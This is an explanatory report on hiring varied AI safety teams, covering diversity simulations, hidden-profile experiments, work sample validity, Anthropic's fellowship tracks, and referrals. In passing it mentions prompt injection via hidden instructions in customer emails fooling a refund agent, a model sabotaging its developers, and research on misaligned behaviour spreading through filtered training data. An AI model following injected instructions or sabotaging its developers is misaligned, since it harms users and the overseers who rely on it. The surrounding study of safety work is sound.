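Romaniega also criticizes the theorem, and derives its main conclusion in a few lines without using copies of problem solvers or probability. If no individual always succeeds and somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, the whole pool obviously beats the best individual. Romaniega also shows that the assumptions have odd consequences. A large enough random team always finds the perfect solution and agrees on it unanimously, and a million copies of one brilliant person do no better than that person alone. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, ability beats diversity.

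Given these criticisms, the theorem is of little use as a guide to hiring. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof but make a similar point. They argue that it shows a random team can win when numbers are large enough, so an employer can learn nothing from it about a particular team of ten. The simulation is better evidence because it uses teams of a realistic size, but its result depends heavily on the kind of problem the team faces.

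### When the strongest individuals win

In the original simulation, a high score is mostly luck. The values on the ring are random, so a rule that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. By contrast, a real expert who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars will probably be good at judging next year's too.

Grim and colleagues therefore changed the ring so that skill could carry over. They gave random values to only some positions and joined them with straight lines, which produced slopes and valleys. Their smoothing factor is the average distance between the random values, so a higher factor means a smoother ring. On smooth rings, some rules did well repeatedly. The best rules nearly always included a step of 1, which lets a solver climb a slope one place at a time. On the smoother rings, they also nearly always included a step of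 12, which lets a solver jump over a valley.

The random team's advantage disappeared at a smoothing factor of about 4. Above that, the top scorers did slightly better. At a factor of 6, they averaged 0.760 and the random team averaged 0.756, on a scale of 0 to 1.

Random teams again did better than top scorers when there were more methods to choose from. At a smoothing factor of 8, top scorers did better when the longest possible step was 12, but random teams did better when it was 24. As a very rough rule, random teams did better when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. One explanation is that with more methods available, a team of similar experts leaves more of them untried.

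Reijula and Kuorikoski added structure to the ring in another way, by hiding a staircase of rising values among the random ones. Only solvers with the right combination of steps could climb it. Teams of top scorers generally beat random teams on these rings, especially when teams were small and the staircase was simple. Random teams did slightly better when teams were large and the staircase needed many different steps.

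Few employers would hire only top scorers or hire entirely at random. The supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* also covers teams of nine that mix top scorers with randomly chosen members. On smoother rings, the best teams had about seven or eight top scorers and one or two random members. The best mix also depended on how the members worked together. When they all searched at once and then moved to the best position anyone had found, the best teams had only three or four top scorers.

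In the same supplement, teams of top scorers did better than teams of randomly chosen members at small sizes and worse at larger ones. A team's first two or three hires should perhaps be the strongest people available, while someone with unusual methods becomes more valuable as the team grows and its members begin to repeat each other.

### How far looking for unknown risks resembles the ring

Variety should be more valuable in looking for risks than in searching the ring, because a safety team needs to find as many of the real risks as possible rather than one good position. Ten similar solvers may find a good position on the ring, but a second person who notices the same risks as the first adds nothing.

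But on the ring, everyone agrees which of two positions is better, so the whole team moves as soon as one solver finds an improvement. Safety staff have to persuade each other, and the usability professionals described earlier often disagreed about how serious a problem was. If a newcomer with a background in fraud points out a danger and nobody else thinks it matters, the team won't act on it. Real teams therefore probably gain less from variety than the simulated ones do.

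It is harder to judge whether skill at spotting one risk carries over to the next. For familiar hazards it clearly does to some extent, since safety professionals spotted more hazards in a mine than students did, and a training session helped construction students spot hazards in photographs they had never seen. Those tasks seem closer to a smooth ring, where strong individuals do well. It is much less clear that someone who is excellent at tricking a chatbot will be good at foreseeing how thousands of AI agents might behave together.

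In *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson illustrates the problem this uncertainty creates by imagining someone choosing a party to explore the American West in the late 18th century. The party needs climbers, hunters and botanists if the land is rugged, but the best mapmakers who can hike will do if it is gentle. Nobody knows how rugged the land is, and finding out is part of the party's job. An AI company has the same problem when it hires people to look for dangers in models it has not yet built. A mixture of proven experts and people with unusual methods is a sensible hedge, since the simulated mixtures did well on several kinds of ring.

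Mayo-Wilson also doubts that real people use anything like the full range of possible methods, because so many have had similar educations and professional training. In the simulation, a random draw produces variety because the pool contains every possible rule in equal numbers. A random draw from people who have all taken the same online course in AI safety would produce a team with similar training. To get the benefit, a company would have to look for people who use methods it lacks, rather than hire at random from its usual applicants.

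The model also doesn't support hiring people who are bad at the work, because even its weakest solvers are capable. The worst solver in the typical run averaged 84.3, while the average position on the ring is worth about 50. Hong and Page's hiring example also uses capable applicants, 1,000 people who score between 60% and 90% on a test. A candidate with an unusual background still has to notice real risks to add to what a team finds.

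### Choosing a team with individual tests

Companies mostly assess applicants one at a time, so it would be convenient if testing individuals could produce a good team. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) studies this mathematically for teams whose performance equals their best member's result on a given occasion. It proves that selecting people by their usual performance can produce poor teams, but that tests of "potential" can produce teams whose performance is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible.

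Suppose a steady candidate always produces an idea worth 6 points, while an erratic candidate produces an idea worth 10 points a quarter of the time and 4 points otherwise, for an average of 5.5. A test of average performance favours the steady candidate. But the best idea from a team of four steady people is always worth 6 points, while a team of four erratic people has a 68% chance of producing at least one 10-point idea, and its best idea is worth 8.1 points on average. A company could identify the erratic candidate's potential by setting several tasks and recording only the best result.

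This works because the four erratic people have their good ideas independently. If they all had the same good idea on the same day, the team would do no better than one of them. Kleinberg and Raghu also prove that for some other measures of team performance, no test of individuals can reliably produce a near-optimal team. Some of these measures are "submodular", meaning that a new member adds less to a larger team.

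Coverage is submodular too, because the team may already have listed some of the risks a newcomer notices. Suppose the earlier example had a fifth candidate, E, who notices risks 6 to 10. A test that counts only how many risks each candidate notices would give B and E the same score, even though E would add four risks to A's list and B would add none.

The company can solve this by comparing each candidate's list with the team's. It hires the person who adds the most to the team's list, updates the list, and repeats. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) proved that this method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible result for a team of that size. In practice the company would also have to decide which of the listed risks are real, and one exercise would give only a rough idea of what a person might notice later.

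### Experiments with real teams

Simulated solvers never misunderstand each other, and Mayo-Wilson points out that in these models adding a member can't make a team worse. A new member can make a real team worse, and Hong and Page themselves mention that differences in identity often bring conflict.

An experiment in software engineering studied a situation fairly similar to a safety team's. Before programmers build something, somebody has to work out what it needs to do, and people who know the subject well may share assumptions they no longer notice. Niknafs and Berry (2012), in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements idea generation during requirements elicitation*, tested whether including people who know nothing about the subject helps. Teams of three brainstormed ideas for a word processor that could handle text running in both directions, such as a mix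 of English and Arabic. The teams differed in how many members already knew about such software.

Niknafs and Berry found some support for including outsiders. A person who doesn't know a field can ask questions that people in it no longer ask. On an AI safety team, that person might be a nurse who asks what a medical chatbot does when a patient lies to it. But the result was modest, and the participants were suggesting useful features rather than looking for dangers. The result also doesn't show that a team made up entirely of outsiders would do well.

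Across workplaces in general, team diversity is only weakly linked to performance. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 615 reports. Demographic diversity, differences in people's jobs and training, and cognitive diversity were all linked to better performance, but each correlation was below 0.1, so each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The link was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and for work that needed creativity.

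That average is a reason to doubt that a varied safety team will be much better at everything. It is weaker evidence about the range of risks the team will notice, because most of these studies measured overall team performance. A varied team might notice more problems but take longer to agree on what to do about them, and the two effects could cancel out in a performance rating. The link was also stronger for complex and creative work, which includes looking for unknown risks.

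### Why people don't mention what they know

A team can include someone who knows about a danger and still overlook it. Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent pay invoices. One employee knows that the agent trusts any email from a colleague's address, another knows that the finance department has stopped checking small payments, and a third knows that attackers recently stole several staff passwords. None of these facts is very alarming alone. Together they mean a thief could send the agent false invoices and probably get paid. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the group can see the right answer only if its members combine facts they hold separately.

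*Pooling of unshared information in group decision making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports a classic experiment in which groups of four students read about three candidates for student body president and chose one. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts. When every student had all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, though the group as a whole had all of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

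Probability explains part of the failure. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. The chance that someone mentions a fact is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, if all four know it, but only 30% if one person does. A discussion therefore tends to go over what everyone already knows, even if nobody is hiding anything or afraid to speak. This is a serious problem for a safety team, because the reason to hire someone different is to gain knowledge the other members lack.

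Later experiments have confirmed the pattern. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. The groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that only one member had, a gap of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of their separately held information tended to make better decisions.

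An easy remedy is to have everyone on a safety team list risks alone before the meeting and then merge the lists. The merged list will include risks that only one person thought of, even if they would not have come up in conversation. Writing the lists separately also means that nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. *Productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) found that this waiting is largely why people who brainstorm aloud come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone.

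Lists alone wouldn't solve the invoice problem, because each employee might leave out a fact that seems harmless by itself. The team still has to talk, and it helps if members know who is the expert on what. *Expert roles and information exchange during discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995) reports that groups discussed more of their separately held information when everyone knew which member had special knowledge of which candidate. Disagreement can help too. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that groups chose better when their members started with different preferences, even if nobody had started with the right one.

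In most of these experiments, students briefly discussed a problem with a known best answer. Colleagues who have worked together for a year may know much better whom to ask about what. But they have also had a year to get used to each other's views, so it may be even more important to put a newcomer's unusual worry on a written list.

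## Work samples: what they predict and what they leave out

Newcomers must pass a company's selection process before they can raise unusual concerns on its safety team, and at AI companies that process often includes a work sample. Psychologists have studied work samples for decades and know roughly how well they predict job performance, but know much less about whether they identify people who will notice different risks.

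### Predictive validity and range restriction

The usual measure of a selection test is its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. Performance normally means a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict the ratings, and a correlation of 1 means they predict them perfectly.

Predictive validity is hard to measure because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Suppose eight candidates take a test and a company hires all of them:

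| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later performance | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.52. If the company had hired only the top four scorers, it would have ratings only for them, and the correlation would be 0.28. The test would look about half as good even though it hadn't changed. This effect is called range restriction because the people the company can study have a narrower range of scores than the people who applied.

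Statisticians can correct for it if they know how much narrower the range is. Let r be the correlation among the people hired, and let U be the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. Then:

corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

In the example, the standard deviations are 2.29 and 1.12, so U is 2.05 and the corrected correlation is 0.52, the same as for all eight candidates. Real data from eight people would rarely match this closely. The bigger practical problem is that most studies lack scores for all applicants, so researchers have to estimate U from another source.

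### The dispute over the correction

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published what became the standard summary of how well different selection methods work. Work samples ranked highest, with a validity of 0.54. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had been correcting far too much for range restriction. The table compares some of the 1998 figures with the revised ones, as given in their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column gives a low-end value, which the true validity should exceed in about nine out of ten workplaces.

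| Selection method | 1998 | 2022 | Low-end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. Some of the estimates changed because of newer data, but the argument is mainly about U.

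When a company hires on the test itself, the range of scores among the people it hires shrinks a lot. If it hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation falls to 0.60 of the original, and U is 1.67. Hiring on something else has a much smaller effect. Suppose a company hires the best 30% of applicants by interview, and interview results correlate at 0.5 with test scores, which is about the highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find between two different methods. The standard deviation of the test scores then falls only to 0.90 of the original, and U is 1.11.

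In most studies, as in the interview example, researchers test existing staff, whom the company chose in some other way. In one large analysis of work samples, 98% of the studies did this. But researchers had usually taken U from the few studies that tested applicants and applied it to all the others. In a European analysis of cognitive tests, 78% of the studies used existing staff. Correcting all the studies for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

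Other personnel psychologists object that Sackett and colleagues assumed, without checking, that existing staff have nearly the full range of scores. The range can narrow when employers study a test they already use for hiring, as they sometimes do, or when weak employees get fired, strong ones get promoted or the best candidates turn down their offers. The critics point to a large set of studies by the US Employment Service, whose manual reports the spread of cognitive test scores in each sample. The spread was narrower than in the working population, so they would keep the correction for this narrowing, and with it the higher estimates for cognitive tests. They add that deliberately cautious estimates are still biased.

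In their 2022 paper, Sackett and colleagues discussed an older analysis of the Employment Service data, which put the standard deviation of test scores among existing staff at 0.67 of that in the wider population. That figure could be right only if nearly all the employers had hired using another test that correlated at least 0.90 with this one, and had rejected most of their applicants. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a figure of 0.94, which calls for almost no correction. When the right correction is unknown, Sackett and colleagues prefer a slight underestimate to a possibly large overestimate.

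Their argument about how range restriction works seems strong, but the critics are right that only data on each group of staff can show how narrow its range is. The dispute is mostly about cognitive tests. If the critics are right overall, the true figure for work samples is probably somewhat above 0.33.

### Choosing between two candidates

If a work sample has a validity of 0.33, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two candidates will be the better performer about 61% of the time. The figure would be 50% for a coin toss and 68% for a test with the old validity of 0.54. Even if the critics were entirely right, an employer would still often pick the weaker of two candidates.

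A wide gap in scores makes the prediction a little more reliable. If one candidate scores one standard deviation above the average and the other scores one below it, the first will do better on the job about 69% of the time.

The test is more useful over many hires. If a company hired the top-scoring tenth of a large pool, those people would, on average, perform as well as someone at the 72nd percentile of that pool. Companies also combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of five common methods, not including work samples, and found an average validity of 0.47, compared with 0.51 using the older figures.

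Structured interviews predict performance better than work samples on average, but their validity varies more between workplaces, so work samples have a slightly higher low-end value in the table. An AI company can't tell from these averages how well its own test predicts performance. The studies cover many occupations, and looking for unknown dangers in a new technology may be unlike most of them.

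### Good performers who notice the same risks

All these figures measure how well supervisors think individuals do their jobs. They don't measure added coverage, which depends on who else is on the team. Three candidates could each build an excellent automated check for flattery and earn top ratings once hired, as the test predicted, but still list much the same dangers in a new model.

Even a work sample that predicted individual performance perfectly would miss the overlap between candidates, because it scores each one separately. Kleinberg and Raghu studied this problem mathematically.

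The way employers design work samples could make the overlap worse. The standard advice is to analyse the job and copy parts of it, and the people who know the job best are those already doing it. A safety team whose members have never thought about money laundering won't set a task that involves it. A former bank investigator would then get no marks for their most useful knowledge.

Supervisors' ratings could have a similar effect. A manager who thinks the main danger is a model sabotaging its own developers may give a high rating to someone who does good work on sabotage, and a lower one to someone who keeps raising worries about lonely teenagers. A test that accurately predicted those ratings would favour candidates who share the manager's view of the risks. No study seems to have measured how often this happens, and a good manager might well reward the person who raises an unexpected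 worry.

### How a test can let outsiders in

Work samples may still produce a more varied team than the methods a company would otherwise use. Years of job experience have a validity of only 0.07 in the revised figures, so a company that requires five years in the field learns very little about who will do well and may turn away most candidates from other fields. Unstructured interviews predict performance better, though still weakly, and they make it easy for interviewers to favour people like themselves.

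Anthropic's experience with a test for performance engineers, who make software run faster on AI chips, supports this. Hume writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that the company needed more of these engineers in late 2023. Hume posted on Twitter asking people to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the company could interview. Hume then spent two weeks designing a take-home test in which candidates sped up a program running on an imaginary chip. The test deliberately required no knowledge of deep learning, since most performance engineers had never worked on it and could learn what they needed on the job.

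About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Several of the best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree and had little experience on paper, but they did well enough on the test for the company to hire them with confidence.

This is one company's account of its own test, and it has the same problem as the eight candidates above, because Anthropic knows how well the people it hired have done but not how well the others would have. It is still a fairly convincing example of a test letting in people whom a CV screen would probably have rejected. It is less clear whether they think differently, since all of them were very good at the same kind of puzzle, and performance engineers are not hired to look for dangers.

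Sackett and colleagues note that people can get better at work samples with study and practice, which is harder to do with a test of general ability. They also note that work samples don't suit jobs in which people learn the main skills after they are hired. A coding exercise can therefore help some outsiders and exclude others. A self-taught programmer with no degree can do well on it, but a hospital pharmacist who would need six months to learn to code will fail it, even if they know more about dangerous drug combinations than anyone on the team.

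### Validity and demographic diversity

Researchers have also studied whether employers must accept less accurate selection to hire a more demographically varied workforce. In American studies, white candidates score higher on average than Black candidates on most selection methods, but the gap varies a lot by method. Sackett and colleagues report average gaps of 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews.

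Suppose scores follow a bell curve and an employer sets the pass mark so that half of the white candidates pass. With a gap of 0.67 standard deviations, about 25% of Black candidates would pass the work sample. With a gap of 0.23, about 41% would pass the structured interview. The adverse impact ratio, which is the Black pass rate divided by the white pass rate, would be 0.50 for the work sample and 0.82 for the interview. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

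*Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, uses revised validity figures to compare combinations of six selection methods, including cognitive tests and structured interviews. It found that leaving out cognitive tests generally had little or no effect on validity but made adverse impact much smaller. Employers would still have to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, though less than people had thought. The tradeoff had long seemed worse because cognitive tests appeared to be among the best predictors of performance and also had the widest score gap between groups.

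Work samples were not among the six methods, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an AI company dropped its coding test. Going by the averages above, a coding test could have nearly as much adverse impact as a cognitive test. A structured interview might be a better choice, since it has a smaller gap and higher average validity.

This research can't show whether a selection method narrows a team's views of possible threats, because it compares racial groups, and demographic differences are a poor guide to what people know or worry about. The two kinds of variety can overlap. For example, someone who speaks Yoruba at home may be the first to notice that a model's safeguards work badly in Yoruba. But a company that wants to know whether its test excludes such people would have to ask about languages, because it couldn't tell from the racial figures.

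### The Anthropic Fellows Program

A two-hour exercise shows only a little of what a person can do. Anthropic also runs a longer work sample, the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which people spend four months on a research project with a mentor from the company. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. If that rate held for all 200, at least 70 would join, more than twice the number who started the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic's choice of fellows could therefore considerably influence what its safety staff think about.

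In its original announcement, Anthropic welcomed people with "unique perspectives" and said it was as interested in newcomers to AI safety as in people who already knew the field, if they showed exceptional technical ability. It still doesn't require a PhD, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. Anthropic lists physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity among the backgrounds of its successful fellows. Although wide for a machine-learning laboratory, this range is narrow for a company whose models are used by patients, investors and teenagers.

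Applicants to the AI safety stream must be fluent in Python. Built In's *Anthropic Fellows Program, AI Safety*, a copy of the mid-2026 posting, describes a process that includes references, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Applicants also need permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. Someone who has spent ten years fighting mobile-money fraud in Kenya might therefore face two obstacles, Python fluency and work permission, before anyone assesses their knowledge of fraud.

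When the fellows arrive, mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Over four months, the mentor can see how the fellow copes with a failed experiment or a confusing result, which a short test can't show. But the fellow mostly shows how well they carry out a project that began with someone else's idea of what matters. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to execute research than about credentials. A fellow who thought all the pitched projects missed the main danger would have few chances to make that case.

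Mentored projects can still reveal new risks. In one, fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the same base model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the researchers had carefully filtered the numbers. Few people would have listed this as a risk beforehand. It isn't clear whether the finding owed more to the fellows' backgrounds, their mentors or luck.

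The fellowship is also a training course, so it may make people more alike. After four months of meeting regularly with one mentor, a physicist will probably have picked up many of that mentor's views about which risks are serious. By the time Anthropic makes an offer, the physicist may think about threats more conventionally than when they applied. But fellows also learn how to explain an unusual worry to colleagues, which could make colleagues more likely to listen.

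Anthropic wrote in an earlier posting that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, and the mid-2026 posting gives a range of 25–50%. Both figures count offers, whereas the 35% figure counts people who joined, so the numbers are compatible. None of them shows whether the fellows who stayed tended to notice different risks from those who left, which is what matters for coverage.

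### Newer tracks and who can enter them

Anthropic has since opened the programme to other kinds of work. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists five tracks in a notice for students: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning and the Anthropic Institute, which covers economics and policy. The notice lists strong Python skills as the main technical requirement.

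The Institute track looks the most likely of the five to bring in a different threat perspective. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)*, a copy of the posting for January 2027, asks for a strong record of empirical research, whereas the AI safety stream asks for a technical background. Possible projects include studying whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders and looking for early signs that AI has begun to improve itself. But applicants must still be fluent in Python. The posting also favours people who can take direction and contribute to the team's priorities over those who need to pursue their own research agenda. This preference is reasonable, but it may put off someone who applied because they thought the team's agenda was missing something.

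Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting from autumn 2026 is for people with a PhD or similar research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Applicants need to have used Claude and its coding tool, Claude Code, in their daily work, but the posting doesn't list Python as a requirement. A legal scholar who has never written a program could probably apply, since Claude Code can write programs from instructions in plain English. Selection typically includes a take-home exercise and conversations about the candidate's research interests.

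The fellows' duties include identifying important open problems in their own fields. This is much closer to problem finding than carrying out a pitched project is. But most of their work is testing and improving how well Claude reasons about subjects such as ethics and regulation. A lawyer who joined might notice a danger the safety staff had overlooked, but looking for such dangers isn't the main purpose of the job.

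Anthropic also runs a residency for senior people, including professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and experienced engineers. Residents don't need a machine learning background. In the announcement, Anthropic argues that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more as models improve. Yet residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Selection ends with a technical assessment, a research discussion and a reference check, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). Of these, the research discussion gives candidates the best chance to show they can spot a neglected problem, if the interviewer asks about one.

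Together, the tracks admit a noticeably wider range of people than the original programme did. They widen access most for people who already have a doctorate, a senior technical job or strong programming skills. Nurses, social workers and fraud investigators, who often see harm before anyone writes a paper about it, would still struggle to get into any of them.

### When Claude could pass the test

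AI models have made work samples harder to use, because most employers want a test that candidates can't have an AI model do for them. Anthropic requires candidates to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless it says otherwise (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, 2025).

Hume made an exception for the performance engineering test because engineers use AI in the job. This worked well at first, but by May 2025 more than half of the candidates would have done better by leaving the whole task to Claude. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume found where that model began to struggle, made that the new starting point and cut the time to two hours. The second version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result in the time allowed.

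Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to show what they could add with AI's help, as they would at work. Others suggested asking candidates to do much better than Claude did alone. But candidates typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, by which time Claude would be far ahead, so their best strategy might be to let Claude work and watch it.

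The third version of Hume's test uses puzzles in which candidates write very short programs with a tiny, unusual set of instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it. But the puzzles are much less like the job than the original test was. Performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design and working out how to check that systems are correct, all of which are hard to test in two hours. A work sample is supposed to predict performance because it copies the job, so a less realistic test may predict it less well.

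Hume reports that early scores on the new test match the quality of candidates' past work. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the test predicts future performance, and a test that only confirmed people's records would be less useful for finding talented outsiders. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so this third version may already need replacing.

AI help can weaken a test even if nobody cheats. When most candidates do best by submitting Claude's answer, their scores bunch together and no longer distinguish them. If 50 candidates for a safety team ask the same model what could go wrong with a new product, their lists may also be roughly the same. A reviewer could easily mistake a fluent list for an original one, especially in an unfamiliar field.

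### Asking candidates to find unlisted risks

A safety team could set a more open work sample. Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. In a conventional task, candidates would write a program that measures how often hidden instructions in a customer's email fool the agent. In an open task, they would read a description of the agent and its permissions, then say what could go wrong.

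On the conventional task, all the candidates work on a danger the team has already thought of, and the best answer is the program that measures it most accurately. On the open task, a machine-learning researcher might also start with hidden instructions. A former shop manager might point out that people return empty boxes, that they share tricks for getting refunds in online groups, and that honest customers will suffer if the agent treats everyone as a thief. The manager couldn't write the program but may well have added three risks to the team's list.

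Candidates would get credit only for real risks that neither the team nor the best available models had listed. This would make AI help much less of a problem, because copying a model's answer would earn nothing. Candidates could use AI freely, and the company would still see what they added.

Hume's account of the take-home suggests why the ability to look for unlisted risks deserves its own test. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped working on the second version when it concluded, as most people did, that no further improvement was possible. When Hume told it how fast a program could actually run, it thought for a while and found the trick. Knowing that there was something left to find helped a great deal. A candidate with a set project has that kind of help from the start, because somebody has already decided that there is a problem worth solving, but someone looking for unlisted risks has to keep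 going without it.

The open task also has serious drawbacks. One lucky idea could decide the result of a short search for risks, whereas Hume wanted a test that gave candidates many chances to show their ability and depended as little as possible on luck. Several tasks on different products would reduce the role of luck but take more of everyone's time.

Candidates might also find the scoring unfair. An answer that earned full marks in March could earn none in April if the team had since hired someone who had already thought of it, so it would be hard for the company to publish a pass mark. The company might do better to check that candidates are capable with a conventional test, then use the open task to choose among those who pass, with a lower technical bar for people who bring knowledge that nobody on the team has.

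Nobody yet knows whether a good result on a work sample that asks candidates to list risks would predict which risks they notice later. A company could find out by keeping every candidate's answers, including those of the people it rejected, and comparing them after a year or two with the problems that had come to light. Ordinary hiring tests are hard to evaluate because only the people hired receive performance ratings, a problem called range restriction. This comparison would largely avoid that problem, because the company can check a list of foreseen risks even for someone it never hired.

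## Referrals and the tendency to recommend similar people

A work sample that gives credit for raising unusual concerns helps only the candidates who get to take it, and in AI safety, reaching that stage often depends on whom a candidate already knows.

### How much AI safety employers rely on trusted contacts

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. The interviewees valued a trusted contact's recommendation more than credentials, interviews and even published papers, mainly because the field has too few supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so most organisations feel they can't risk hiring someone who turns out to need a lot of help.

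The person recommending a candidate must be someone whose standards the employer knows. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors so often call their students brilliant. If a well-known safety researcher who has supervised 20 fellows calls one of them the best so far, the employer knows roughly what that means. A hospital pharmacist's manager might give equally strong praise for equally good reasons, but an AI company would struggle to interpret it. Outsiders know fewer people who could recommend them, and the recommendations they do get count for less.

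According to MATS Research, organisations mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. A mentor can vouch for that more easily than for someone's ability to notice a danger outside the agenda, since the fellowship may never have called for it. Most of the technical organisations expect people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

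MATS Research describes its report on these interviews as a synthesis of impressions, and it spoke to fewer people about policy jobs than about technical ones. It also trains researchers these organisations hire, so it benefits when employers value mentors' evaluations.

Hiring for jobs outside research, such as operations and programme management, seems to work much the same way. In a smaller round of seven interviews and one written reply in 2026, four people said that personal connections were the most common channel, and all but one of the others implied it. They described hiring someone they already knew, taking a departing colleague's suggestion or following up a meeting at a conference. Most worked on policy or field-building, and few came from technical organisations. The interviewers were trying to move into AI safety, so they may have been quick to notice obstacles. Neither set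 of interviews shows what share of an AI company's safety staff came through referrals.

AI has probably made employers rely on contacts more. Applying now takes so little effort that one AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single position. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Employers can avoid much of that trouble by calling a trusted former colleague.

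### What a referral tells an employer

It is hard to find out whether referred workers are better because company records cover only the people the company hired. Studies of hiring tests have the same problem. If referred applicants are better on average but managers set a lower bar for friends of staff, the referred employees could perform worse than their colleagues, even though a referral was a good sign in an applicant.

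This may be why the evidence is mixed. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) cite one study in which referred call-centre workers did better than others and another in which referred bank tellers did worse. They also cite work by Burks and colleagues on nine firms in three industries, where referred workers performed about as well as others on most measures but were less likely to leave.

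Pallais and Sands avoided the problem by hiring almost every applicant. In 2013 they asked experienced workers on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, to recommend others. They invited the recommended people to apply, along with a random sample of other workers, and hired all who would work for $3 an hour or less. Four months later, they offered both groups a new job at what looked like an unrelated firm, where none of the referrers worked.

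Among those who took the new job, referred workers submitted work on 76% of days and the others on about 66%. When the job ended, 82% of the referred workers applied to continue, compared with about 62% of the others. The workers' CVs did not explain these gaps, so the referrals gave the employer new information. But having a referral explained only about 1% of the variation in submitting work, because workers within each group differed so much.

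A small advantage can still have a large effect on hiring. Pallais and Sands simulated an employer that hires the half of applicants it expects to be most reliable. If the employer saw only CVs, it would hire 58% of the referred applicants and 39% of the others. If it could also see who had a referral, it would hire 79% of the referred applicants and 9% of the others. This would increase the share of days on which its hires submit work only from 78.5% to 79.1%.

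An AI safety team might gain more from referrals than employers on oDesk did, because supervisors are scarce and a bad hire would take up their time. But the team might also lose more if the people it hires think alike. That hardly mattered in the oDesk jobs, which involved routine tasks such as answering questions about flight prices.

Another of their experiments found a benefit more relevant to safety work. Pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public-service advertisement, and each partner had a requirement the other couldn't see, such as that the slogan be three words long or in capitals. Referred workers did much better when paired with the person who had recommended them than with someone else's referrer. Friends may therefore be better at combining what each of them knows, which teams in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to do. A safety team made up of friends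 might be good at sharing knowledge, but its members' knowledge might be less varied.

### Similarity by choice and by availability

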